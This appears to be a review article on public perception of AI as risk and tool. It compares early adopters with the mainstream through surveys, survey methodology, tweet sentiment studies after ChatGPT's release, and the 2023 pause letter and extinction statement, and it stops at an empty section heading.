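# Public perception of AI as a risk and as a tool: early adopters and the mainstream in surveys

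## Early adopters, the mainstream public and how surveys compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing text, recognizing a face or reading a medical scan. AI became widely discussed, and its use spread fast, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers written requests in ordinary language, in November 2022. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 79% of American adults had used or interacted with AI in the month before the center's summer survey. When asked how AI would affect the country over the next ten years, 39% expected a negative effect and 18% a positive one.

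Researchers who study public perception of AI ask how much good and harm people expect from it and what they want governments and companies to do about it. People who adopted AI early, work with it or frequently use it tend to judge it differently from the mainstream public, meaning the adult population as a whole. The size of the difference, and the issues on which it appears, depend on whom researchers count as early adopters and exactly what they ask.

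### Rogers's adopter categories

The idea of the early adopter comes from research on farming. In the 1950s, American researchers noticed that the first farmers to try new methods tended to have larger farms, more schooling and more money, and to be more willing to take risks. The sociologist Everett Rogers built a general theory on such observations in his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He ranked people by when they first adopted an innovation, assumed that the dates form a bell curve, and divided the curve at fixed numbers of standard deviations from the average date.

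| Category | Share of adopters | Date of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | Between two and one before |
| Early majority | 34% | Between one before and the average |
| Late majority | 34% | Between the average and one after |
| Laggards | 16% | More than one after |

Rogers's percentages follow from the shape of the curve, so they are the same for hybrid corn and smartphones and don't show how fast a technology will spread. Rogers also described early adopters as people whose neighbors respect them and ask their advice, so their approval reassures the majority. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more than a year earlier but had a worse opinion of it, whereas Rogers's account suggests that opinion should improve as use spreads.

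The theory also fits AI badly because Rogers assumed that people decide whether to adopt an innovation, as a farmer decides whether to buy new seed. AI often reaches people without any such decision, inside products they already had. Pew Research Center, in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), reported on AI summaries and smart speakers alongside chatbots. People choose to visit a chatbot, but a search engine may show an AI summary to someone who only wanted to search. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, told their respondents that AI includes photo applications that recognize faces and services that recommend music and movies. By that definition, many smartphone owners adopted AI years before ChatGPT, probably without noticing.

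Surveys differ on how many people don't use AI. In February and March 2026, 16% of adults told Annenberg that they had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. In March, 27% told Quinnipiac that they had never used AI tools. "Never" is the stricter condition, so it should give the smaller number. Part of the reason it didn't may be that Quinnipiac interviews by telephone and Annenberg uses an online panel, but "interact with" is also much broader than "use". YouGov (2026) has a separate category for people who have seen AI used but have never used it themselves.

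By 2026, using AI was no longer enough to make someone an early adopter. In the United States, 79% of adults used it in a given month, which put the country well into Rogers's late majority, the band that ends at 84%. In work on AI, "early adopter" therefore needs a looser meaning, covering anyone who took up the technology before most people did, whichever of Rogers's bands they fall into.

### Four groups that stand in for early adopters

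Surveys rarely record when a person first used AI, so most evidence on early adopters comes from four groups that are easier to find: frequent users, AI experts, software developers and people who post about AI online.

Frequent users are the highest-use group in a survey of the general public, and each pollster defines that group differently. Annenberg counts people as heavy users if they used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, which came to 34% of adults in summer 2026. Light users used it a few times or less, and non-users did not use it at all. These categories measure recent use, so they don't show when someone first tried AI. A retired teacher who began last spring and a programmer who began in 2022 both count as heavy users if they use AI daily, while someone who tried ChatGPT in its first week but disliked it and stopped counts as a non-user. People also move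 between groups. Annenberg asked 1,237 people the question twice, about four months apart, and their answers correlated at 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same place relative to everyone else.

Frequent AI use is also more common among people with higher incomes. In Quinnipiac's survey, 62% of employed people in households earning over $200,000 used AI for their jobs, compared with 11% of those in households earning under $50,000. In the richest households, 52% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% in the poorest. Income may therefore explain part of any gap in opinion between frequent users and other people.

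AI experts, whose research or job is in AI, have known the technology longest and best understand how it works. Which experts a survey covers depends on the list the researcher uses. Lists of authors and speakers at scientific conferences leave out engineers who do not publish and people who sell AI products or manage their use. Experts also earn their living from AI, which may make them hopeful about it, or hopeful people may simply have chosen the field.

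Software developers had AI assistants for writing code before ChatGPT existed, so as an occupation they were early adopters in Rogers's sense. They can also check the output by running the code. AI may change their own jobs, and they mostly judge it as a working tool, so their answers are less informative about how they see its effect on schools or elections. Surveys that recruit through programming websites miss developers who do not visit those sites.

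Posts about AI are dated, so researchers can go back to the first days after a product's release, before any pollster had a questionnaire ready, and sort the posts into favorable and unfavorable. But because they are counting posts, one busy account can outweigh hundreds of people who read and don't post. Max Roser, of the research publication Our World in Data, turned to surveys for this reason, writing in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) that "the online world is far from representative."

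### Risk and benefit as separate judgments

Many people see AI as both risky and beneficial, so their views do not fit on a single line from useful tool to danger. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison asked 2,519 adults to rate AI's risk to society and, in a separate question, its benefit to society. Of these adults, 85.6% rated AI at least "somewhat risky" and 75.0% rated it at least "somewhat beneficial". At least 60.6% must have given both answers, because the 14.4% who did not call AI risky and the 25.0% who did not call it beneficial make up at most 39.4% of the sample.

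Much of that overlap consists of mild answers. Half the sample chose "somewhat beneficial". If only the two strongest answers are counted, the figures drop to 48.6% for risk and 25.5% for benefit, and those could in principle be separate groups of people.

Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern separately, where other surveys use one question. In March 2026, 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. The overlap was larger among people who said they knew more about AI. Of those who said they knew a great deal, 44% were excited and 79% concerned, so at least 23% were both. Of those who said they knew hardly anything, 12% were excited and 70% concerned, so at most 12% were both. Although knowledge was self-reported, the pattern is difficult to explain with a single scale from fear to enthusiasm. Ipsos's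 *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that across 32 countries almost as many people were excited as nervous, and that often the same people were both.

Survey answers also depend on whose risk is being asked about. In the Wisconsin survey, respondents expected about as much benefit for themselves as for society, but far less risk. The share choosing the two strongest answers on risk fell from 48.6% for society to 34.7% for "the average American" and 24.1% for themselves, while the shares for benefit were 25.5%, 22.7% and 25.3%. ABC News, in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), reported an October 2026 poll in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good, while 50% called it good for themselves and 49% bad. Balara (2025), in *How do voters feel about AI?*, reported that half of voters in a Fox News poll a year earlier thought AI was a good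 thing in day-to-day life, while 37% thought it was good for society. A person can therefore use AI every day and expect to gain from it while consistently fearing what it will do to the country.

People asked for one overall opinion of AI also have to combine their views on very different subjects. Across its two 2026 surveys, Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. The net score (the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones) ranged from +41 for medical research to −63 for personal privacy and data security.

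### Samples, weights and margins of error

All of these percentages are estimates for at least about 260 million American adults, based on surveys of one or a few thousand. Their accuracy depends first on how respondents got into the survey. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, so that each has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos keep standing panels of people recruited at random, mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses.

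In an opt-in panel, people sign up to take surveys, and the pollster draws a sample from those who did. This is cheaper but can give badly wrong results. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its random panel, 3% agreed. A particular worry for surveys about AI is that people who join online panels, being at ease with software, may well use AI more than the average adult.

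Pollsters use weighting to correct some of the differences between a sample and the population. If college graduates make up 40% of adults but only 30% of a sample, the pollster counts each graduate's answers 1.33 times (40 divided by 30) and everyone else's 0.86 times (60 divided by 70). CBS News (2026) reported that a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May 2026 was weighted by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting corrects only for the traits used, and these did not include AI use. If the graduates who join a panel are keener on AI than those who do not, giving their answers more weight makes the error worse.

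Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range that allows for this. At the usual 95% confidence, a pollster who repeated the survey many times would find the true figure inside the range about 19 times in 20. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%,

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*).

For Annenberg's 1,320 respondents, this formula gives a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. Weighting adds to the uncertainty because a few heavily weighted people can strongly affect the results. Annenberg reports a "design effect" of 1.67, which means that the sample is only as informative as a simple random sample of about 790 people. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives roughly the ±3.48 points that the center reports. The margin is wider for any smaller group within the sample.

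A poll's margin of error applies to a single percentage, though readers often apply it to the lead of one answer over another. The lead's margin can be up to twice as large, because each person who moves from "good" to "bad" changes the lead by two people. In the October poll that ABC News reported, which had a margin of ±2 points, the 50% who called AI good for them and the 49% who called it bad are statistically tied.

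These calculations do not account for misleading questions or for people who refuse to take part. The method note of the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) poll states, "Sampling error is not the only cause of differences in polls." It adds that differences between the poll's results and those of older telephone surveys may partly reflect the move to an online questionnaire.

### Five surveys, five wordings

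In November 2026 Roser compared five recent American surveys to see how much the wording mattered. He included only probability samples, which removes one explanation for any differences among them. The two not yet mentioned are Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), with 3,488 adults, and a Bentley University and Gallup survey of 3,270 adults, which Gallup described in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

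| Survey | What people judged | Answers on offer | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Their feelings about AI's growing role in everyday life | Mainly excited; mainly concerned; both to the same degree | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does good or harm | More good than harm; equal amounts; more harm than good | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the U.S. over the next 10 years | Five steps from very positive to very negative, with "equal" in the middle | 18% | 35% | 39% |
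| Quinnipiac University, March | What AI will do in their day-to-day lives | More good than harm; more harm than good | 34% | none | 55% |
| ABC News, with The Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Degrees of good and bad, "extremely" at either end | 42% | none | 57% |

The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, and much of that variation comes from whether the poll offered a middle answer. When it did, 35% to 52% of people chose that answer and fewer than one in five were positive. When people had to pick a side or volunteer that they had no opinion, a third or more were positive.

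However, the middle answer does not seem to draw proportionally from the positive and negative sides. Among respondents who gave a positive or negative answer, the positive share was 15% in Pew's survey, 19% in Gallup's, 32% in Annenberg's, 38% in Quinnipiac's and 42% in the ABC poll. If the middle answer drew proportionally from both sides, these figures should be close together. A plausible reading is that people who mildly approve of AI choose the middle answer when it is offered, while those who disapprove tend to stay negative. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", which fits this reading. But the five pollsters also asked about different things, from feelings about daily life to the fate of the country in ten years. Isolating the effect of the middle answer would require asking two random halves of a sample the same question, with the middle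 option offered to only one half.

Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", can include both daily users who dread what AI will do to the job market and people with no strong feeling either way. Pew's 9% is the share of Americans whose excitement about AI outweighs their concern, so it leaves out people who are excited but at least as concerned. Quinnipiac, which asked about excitement by itself three months earlier, found that nearly four times as many were excited.

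Even so, negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys, by 43 points in Pew's, 30 in Gallup's, 21 in both Annenberg's and Quinnipiac's, and 15 in ABC's. Sampling error cannot explain even the smallest of these leads, since doubling the ABC poll's margin of error gives only 4 points, or 5.6 for questions that went to half the sample.

The phrase "no matter how you ask" in Roser's title is a little too strong, because some pollsters have asked and got a different answer. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 2,011 registered voters by the commercial firm HarrisX, in which 56% viewed AI favorably and 36% unfavorably. When Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters whether "AI programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, they split almost evenly, 41% to 40%. Both surveys left out adults who are not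 registered to vote, and the second named a familiar product, which may bring to mind a handy tool more readily than "artificial intelligence" does. Opt-in sampling alone does not produce favorable results, since YouGov's opt-in panel gave answers much like those in Roser's set. In March 2026, 47% of its respondents expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, and 16% expected them to be mostly or entirely positive.

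Survey results are least consistent on how AI affects people personally. Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives by 55% to 34%, while the ABC poll found a tie on whether AI was good or bad for people personally. The polls were conducted seven months apart, one by telephone and the other online. Quinnipiac also asked what AI *will* do, and a person may be content with today's chatbots and still expect trouble from later AI.

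## Opinion before ChatGPT and among its first users, 2016 to early 2023

Before ChatGPT, surveys about AI mostly asked people to judge a technology they did not know they were using. In June 2018 the social scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe showed American adults a list of ten products and asked which ones used AI. All ten relied on AI or on machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples). Of the respondents, 63% picked virtual assistants and 56% picked driverless cars, but fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon (Center for the Governance of AI, *General attitudes toward AI*, 2019). Most people must have got their idea of AI from somewhere other than their own use of it, and newspapers were one likely source.

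### Thirty years of news coverage

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million. They kept over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to rate each paragraph's attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and mark any specific hopes and fears. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was above the midpoint and as pessimistic if it was below.

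Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years, and coverage of both kinds rose steeply after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worry about jobs also rose sharply, while the hope that AI would make work easier became rarer.

The counts of particular fears are small. Fast and Horvitz had only 231 mentions of loss of control, and they accepted a label if one of the three readers chose it. When they checked that rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They also treated the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion. To test this, they trained a program to recognize fear of losing control and ran it on posts from the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015, where the fear rose in the same way. This gives their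 assumption some support, but the test covered only one fear, and people who discuss AI on Reddit are hardly typical of the public.

Journalists also got much of their AI news from the companies that make AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analyzed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Reporters rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand. Right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics,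 while left-leaning outlets emphasized discrimination and privacy.

Industry figures were sometimes negative about AI. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the British articles, and the New York Times had named him in 2015 as one of the people most worried about AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reported that many computer scientists complained in private of relentlessly negative stories about "killer robots". The counts from both newspaper studies give little support to that complaint. They suggest that people with little experience of knowingly using AI were reading a good deal about what its makers thought of it.

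### American opinion in 2018

YouGov interviewed 2,387 people for Zhang and Dafoe's survey and selected 2,000 who together resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education. Each respondent read a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. 41% supported developing AI further, 22% opposed it, 28% neither supported nor opposed it and 10% did not know, for a net score of +19. Examples such as disease diagnosis may have made the answers somewhat more favorable.

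| Group | Support developing AI |
|---|---|
| Household income above $100,000 | 59% |
| Computer science or programming experience | 58% |
| Four-year college degree | 57% |
| Computer science or engineering degree | 56% |
| All adults | 41% |
| Women | 35% |
| Household income below $30,000 | 33% |
| High school education or less | 29% |

People with programming experience are the closest group to early adopters in this survey. They also tend to have more education and higher incomes, so Zhang and Dafoe ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each trait is associated with support when the others are held constant. Programming experience still predicted support, as did being male, being under 38, being a Democrat, having a degree, having a high income and having no religion.

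The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A* lists 735 of the 2,000 respondents as having computer science or programming experience, far more than could have been working programmers. Either the question counted anyone who had once taken a class, or the online panel attracted people comfortable with computers. If weighting left the group's size roughly unchanged, about a third of the other respondents supported developing AI.

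Zhang and Dafoe suggested, citing an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, that the less enthusiastic groups were those whose jobs were easier to automate. Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) was blunter, describing people who didn't support developing AI as "those least likely to be involved in designing it" and the most likely to suffer from it. The survey can't show that these groups were less enthusiastic because they feared for their jobs.

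Few Americans regarded AI as an urgent danger. Respondents each rated five of 15 global risks, and they put harmful consequences of AI among the least likely in the next ten years and the least severe. Yet 82% agreed that AI, robots or both need careful management. Asked about far more capable machines in the future, 12% expected the result to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" and another 21% expected it to be bad on balance. So even in 2018 there was a good deal of worry alongside net support, but it was about machines that did not exist yet.

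As in 2026, the size of the favorable share depended on the question. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 survey by Northeastern University and Gallup in which 77% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people work and live over the next ten years and 23% expected a negative one. Those figures add up to 100%, so there was no middle answer. The October 2026 ABC poll had no middle answer either, and 42% called AI good for society. The questions differ, but the 35-point gap is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

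People in other countries shared Americans' mixed feelings about AI. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* and found the four feelings named in the title in every country, in different proportions.

### How researchers score tweets

After ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022, many people posted their reactions on Twitter (now X). Researchers summarized thousands of these posts using sentiment analysis, which classifies texts as positive, negative or neutral.

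The simplest way to measure sentiment is to count the words in a text that appear on a list of positive words, such as "love", and negative words, such as "wrong". A trained classifier instead learns from posts that people have labeled, and gives each new post a probability of being positive, negative or neutral. Both methods measure the feeling in the text, which may not be a feeling about AI. For example, "I'm miserable because ChatGPT is down" expresses a negative feeling, but the writer likes ChatGPT. Some researchers therefore classify stance, meaning whether the writer is for or against a particular thing.

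In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) used word counts to compare about 33,000 people who used AI hashtags with 9,851 people whose Twitter profiles suggested that they were AI experts. The experts scored higher on both negative words (0.60 against 0.248) and positive words (3.25 against 0.82). Manikonda and Kambhampati concluded from the negative-word scores that the experts were more negative. But the experts also had a higher ratio of positive to negative words, 5.4 to 1 against 3.3 to 1, so one could just as well call them more positive.

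The comparison group was not the mainstream public either. The commonest occupations in its profiles included manager, entrepreneur, consultant and founder.

### ChatGPT's first week

Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) set out to study ChatGPT's early adopters in *I think this is the most disruptive technology*. The people they studied had posted an English tweet containing the word "ChatGPT" between December 5 and 7, 2022, five to seven days after its release, and some may never have tried it.

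The researchers collected about 18,000 tweets and removed retweets and duplicates, which left 10,732. They then deleted punctuation, links, emojis and very common words, along with "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "AI", which appeared too often to help distinguish one tweet from another. They also reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "gets" and "getting" both became "get".

Haque and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation to find out what people were discussing. This statistical method finds groups of words that tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and gives each tweet a probability of belonging to each topic. Researchers have to choose the number of topics. Haque and colleagues tried numbers from 5 to 60, found that 9 to 12 gave the most coherent groups, and settled on nine after reading samples of the tweets. They named each topic after looking at its main words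 and 30 of its tweets.

The researchers first tried an automatic sentiment tool, but it marked some tweets that discussed both good and bad points as negative. They also wanted to see the screenshots that many people had attached. So they drew 100 random tweets from each topic and labeled them by hand. Two researchers labeled each set and settled disagreements by discussion. They used "neutral" for tweets that were balanced or unclear.

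| Topic | Positive | Negative | What people wrote about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and creativity | 92% | 8% at most | Poems, jokes, parodies |
| Natural language processing | 83% | 14% | Lifelike text, but sometimes shallow or false |
| Software development | 81% | 6% | Help with writing and debugging code |
| Chatbot intelligence | 78% | 20% | Skill at hard requests; fear of hacking and terrorism |
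| Business development | 75% | 5% | Pitches, plans, customer service |
| Future careers | 75% | 16% | More productive work; fear of losing jobs |
| Search engines | 54% | 15% | A rival to Google; unverified information |
| Education | 52% | 32% | Teaching help; students cheating on essays |
| Question answering | 38% | 22% | Tests of its knowledge; confident mistakes |

People were happiest with ChatGPT when they were playing with it or could check its work, as programmers can. They were less happy when they had to rely on it for facts. They were most negative about its use in education, where much of the worry was about what other people, namely students, would do with it.

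A sample of 100 tweets has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of the middle rows means little, but chance can't explain the 40-point gap between entertainment and education. The unweighted average of the nine positive shares is 70%. This differs from the positive share of all the tweets because the researchers labeled the same number from each topic, though the topics differed in size.

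Some of the positive labels also seem generous. One tweet in the entertainment topic was labeled positive, though it only repeats a request for a scene from the sitcom *Friends* in the style of Shakespeare and gives no opinion of ChatGPT. The writer presumably enjoyed the result, but enjoying a parody is weak evidence of a favorable view of AI.

### Programmers, writers and illustrators

Software practitioners were the largest identifiable occupational group in Haque and colleagues' data, followed by academics and students. Other researchers asked whether people's opinions varied by occupation.

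For *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) collected English tweets from January 2019 to March 2023 about ChatGPT, image generators such as Midjourney, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and other generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). After removing 872,893 tweets by accounts that looked automated, they had about 3.1 million tweets by 1.1 million users. They identified the 30 most common occupations from users' profiles. To score each tweet's sentiment, they used a trained classifier and subtracted the probability that the tweet was negative from the probability that it was positive.

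Their comparison was more careful than most in two ways. They averaged each user's scores before averaging across users, so people who tweeted often did not count more. They also compared each occupation's tweets about generative AI with a random sample of tweets by people in the same occupation, because people in some occupations are gloomier than others whatever the subject.

People in most occupations were more positive about generative AI than about other things. Product managers, data scientists, scientists, traders and lawyers were especially favorable. Streamers, artists and writers were comparatively negative, and illustrators were by far the most negative. Their main complaint was that companies had trained image generators on artists' work without permission. One user wrote on Twitter that Stable Diffusion's training data was "based on art theft".

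Miyazaki and colleagues also compared these scores with published estimates of how much AI overlaps with the tasks of each job. With one estimate, based on a survey, more exposed occupations were more positive, with a correlation of 0.71. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply disliked whatever threatened their work. With another estimate, based on the text of patents, the correlation was only 0.26 and could easily have been chance. The comparison included only about 16 occupations, judging by the significance levels, and leaving out illustrators cut the stronger correlation to 0.47. The estimates also don't distinguish jobs that AI makes easier from jobs it replaces, so data scientists who find AI useful and writers who compete with it may both count as highly exposed.

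Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, looked at particular skills instead. They analyzed nearly 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, in many languages, posted by 1.6 million users in the chatbot's first nine weeks. They used a later OpenAI model to classify each tweet's stance and to match users' profiles with a standard American database that rates the skills each occupation requires. People in jobs that need more mathematics were more likely to post favorable tweets, while people in jobs that need more writing were less likely to. The differences were modest, with each additional unit on the writing measure associated with about 10% lower odds of a favorable tweet rather than a neutral one.

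On December 10, 2022, a user announced that he had published a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors responded with a wave of criticism. Like the illustrators, they raised ethical as well as economic objections, and wrote about artistic integrity and the value of creative work, so fear of being replaced explains only part of their hostility.

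### Did opinion change, or did the speakers?

In *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023) followed the discussion for longer, from December 5, 2022 to June 10, 2023. They took a public collection of #ChatGPT tweets and removed near-duplicates, advertisements and the most active 1% of accounts, which left 314,645 tweets. A classifier rated 35% of these positive, 46% neutral and 19% negative. Between December and June the negative share fell from 21.8% to 13.9%, while the positive share rose only from 35.8% to 38.0%. Neutral tweets made up most of the difference. Tweets about jobs and cybersecurity were mainly negative at the start and hardly changed, and tweets about lawyers became more negative.

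The researchers tested three classifiers on 1,000 tweets they had labeled themselves and chose the best one. It correctly identified an average of 68% of the tweets in each of the three categories, compared with about 33% for random guessing. It labeled too many tweets positive and too few negative. If its errors stayed similar from month to month, the trend is more reliable than the levels. But the subject matter changed as Google and Microsoft released rival chatbots, and the errors may have changed with it.

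Rauchfleisch and colleagues found the opposite trend in the first nine weeks, when the discussion became more critical. They attribute this mainly to new people joining it. Programmers and others in technical jobs tended to post about ChatGPT early, while people in writing jobs tended to join later and were less favorable. By this account, average opinion became less favorable because skeptics joined the discussion, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

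Good evidence supports part of this explanation, as users who joined later had a slightly less favorable average stance. But this comparison does not show whether individual users changed their opinions. To find out, researchers would have to compare each user's earlier and later tweets, and the average user in this dataset posted only 2.4. Not every early group was enthusiastic, either. Users in countries with more individualistic cultures joined earlier but were more negative than others.

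Miyazaki and colleagues followed individual users, comparing what they wrote about AI in general during the 60 days before and after their first tweet about a generative AI tool. People mentioned AI more often afterward, but on average their sentiment did not change. Of the 30 occupations, only illustrators, content creators and data scientists showed a statistically significant rise in sentiment. With 30 tests at the usual threshold, one or two such results would be expected by chance, so the rise among illustrators is weak evidence that their views softened.

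The falling negative share in the longer study may also reflect who was posting. Marketers have more reason than critics to add #ChatGPT to a tweet, and marketing became one of the most frequent topics from January onward. Critics may have lost interest. One study collected tweets by hashtag and the other by any mention of the name, so their trends could differ even over the same weeks.

### From tweets to public opinion

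Miyazaki and colleagues concluded that the general public's sentiment toward generative AI was mostly positive, and noted that this seemed to conflict with news reports that people were afraid. Their data support that conclusion only for people who chose to tweet in English about particular AI tools.

Such people were a small minority even of ChatGPT's users. Koonchanok and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users in January 2023. The 1.6 million people in the study by Rauchfleisch and colleagues would be at most 1.6% of that number, even if they had all used ChatGPT. Computer programmers wrote 14% of the tweets for which the researchers could identify the user's occupation. Only about a quarter of the tweets they could place in a country came from the United States. People who tried ChatGPT once and lost interest would probably not appear in the data.

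The positive share also depends heavily on the method. Haque and colleagues labeled tweets by hand and found an average of 70% positive across topics in early December, while Koonchanok and colleagues used a classifier and found 36% positive for that month. Rauchfleisch and colleagues, who classified stance, found 31%. Opinion can't have differed that much in the same few weeks. In the two larger studies, about half the tweets were neutral, often because they passed on news or described a use without judging it. Haque and colleagues seem to have counted many descriptions of successful use as positive.

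Classifiers can also respond to the wrong part of a tweet. *ChatGPT in education* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tweet in its data that fondly recalls an engineering professor who made his students use slide rules, then introduces a discussion of ChatGPT. The classifier gave the tweet a 77% probability of being positive, although the warmth in it is for the professor.

Even if every tweet were classified correctly, the results would not measure how much harm people expected from AI, because most of the favorable tweets were about what ChatGPT had just done for the writer. Surveys about risk ask what AI will do to society. Pew Research Center had already found in 2021 and 2022 that more Americans were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited, and a good experience with a chatbot gave them no particular reason to change their minds.

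Criticism of the tool is an equally poor guide to whether people see AI as a risk. In another tweet from Li and colleagues' data, a user complains that ChatGPT's software recommendations are often incorrect. The classifier rated the tweet negative, but a person who thinks AI works badly may see little danger in it. By contrast, in one of the worried tweets about careers in Haque and colleagues' data, a user predicts that AI will take over many coding jobs because it can do in seconds what takes people weeks. That user seems to have thought more highly of ChatGPT's abilities than many of the people who were having fun with it.

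## Public warnings, news coverage and rising concern, 2023 and 2024

Like the Twitter user who expected AI to take over coding jobs, the people who gave the most prominent warnings about it in the spring of 2023 thought it was very capable. Some of them ran the companies building it.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, issued the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The institute also asked for more conventional measures,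 such as new regulators, legal liability for harm and watermarks to identify AI-generated material. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it added that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

By March 29 more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The total later reached 31,810, but it is a poor measure of opinion within the field because the institute invited anyone to sign. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that early signatures included fake ones for Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute then began verifying new signers.

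On May 30 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. IT Brew (2023) noted that the signatories did not include Meta's leaders or LeCun, who, like Hinton and Bengio, had won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing.

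The statement was easier to sign than the letter because it did not call for any specific action, so the head of a laboratory could sign it and keep training larger models. Since signers volunteered, neither list shows how common these fears were among AI experts, and measuring that requires a survey.

### The distraction objection

Other experts objected within days. The first work cited in the pause letter was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied on March 31. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors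 of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the actions of the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, said that "ignoring active harms right now" was a privilege some people do not have. Nature's editors similarly urged people in a 2023 editorial to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already posing risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers that editorial. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this argument the "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

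The argument is that people may care less about bias, false information or lost jobs after hearing about extinction, and that institutions may spend their limited time and money on the wrong problem. Neither group of signers had told people to ignore present harms, so the critics' complaint was about emphasis. The pause letter mentioned propaganda and the automation of jobs in the same paragraph as "nonhuman minds", and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks.

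People on both sides had worked on AI for years, and they disagreed about which harms deserved attention first. Their dispute therefore does not show whether AI experts were more or less worried than the public.

### Pew's question and the jump in 2023

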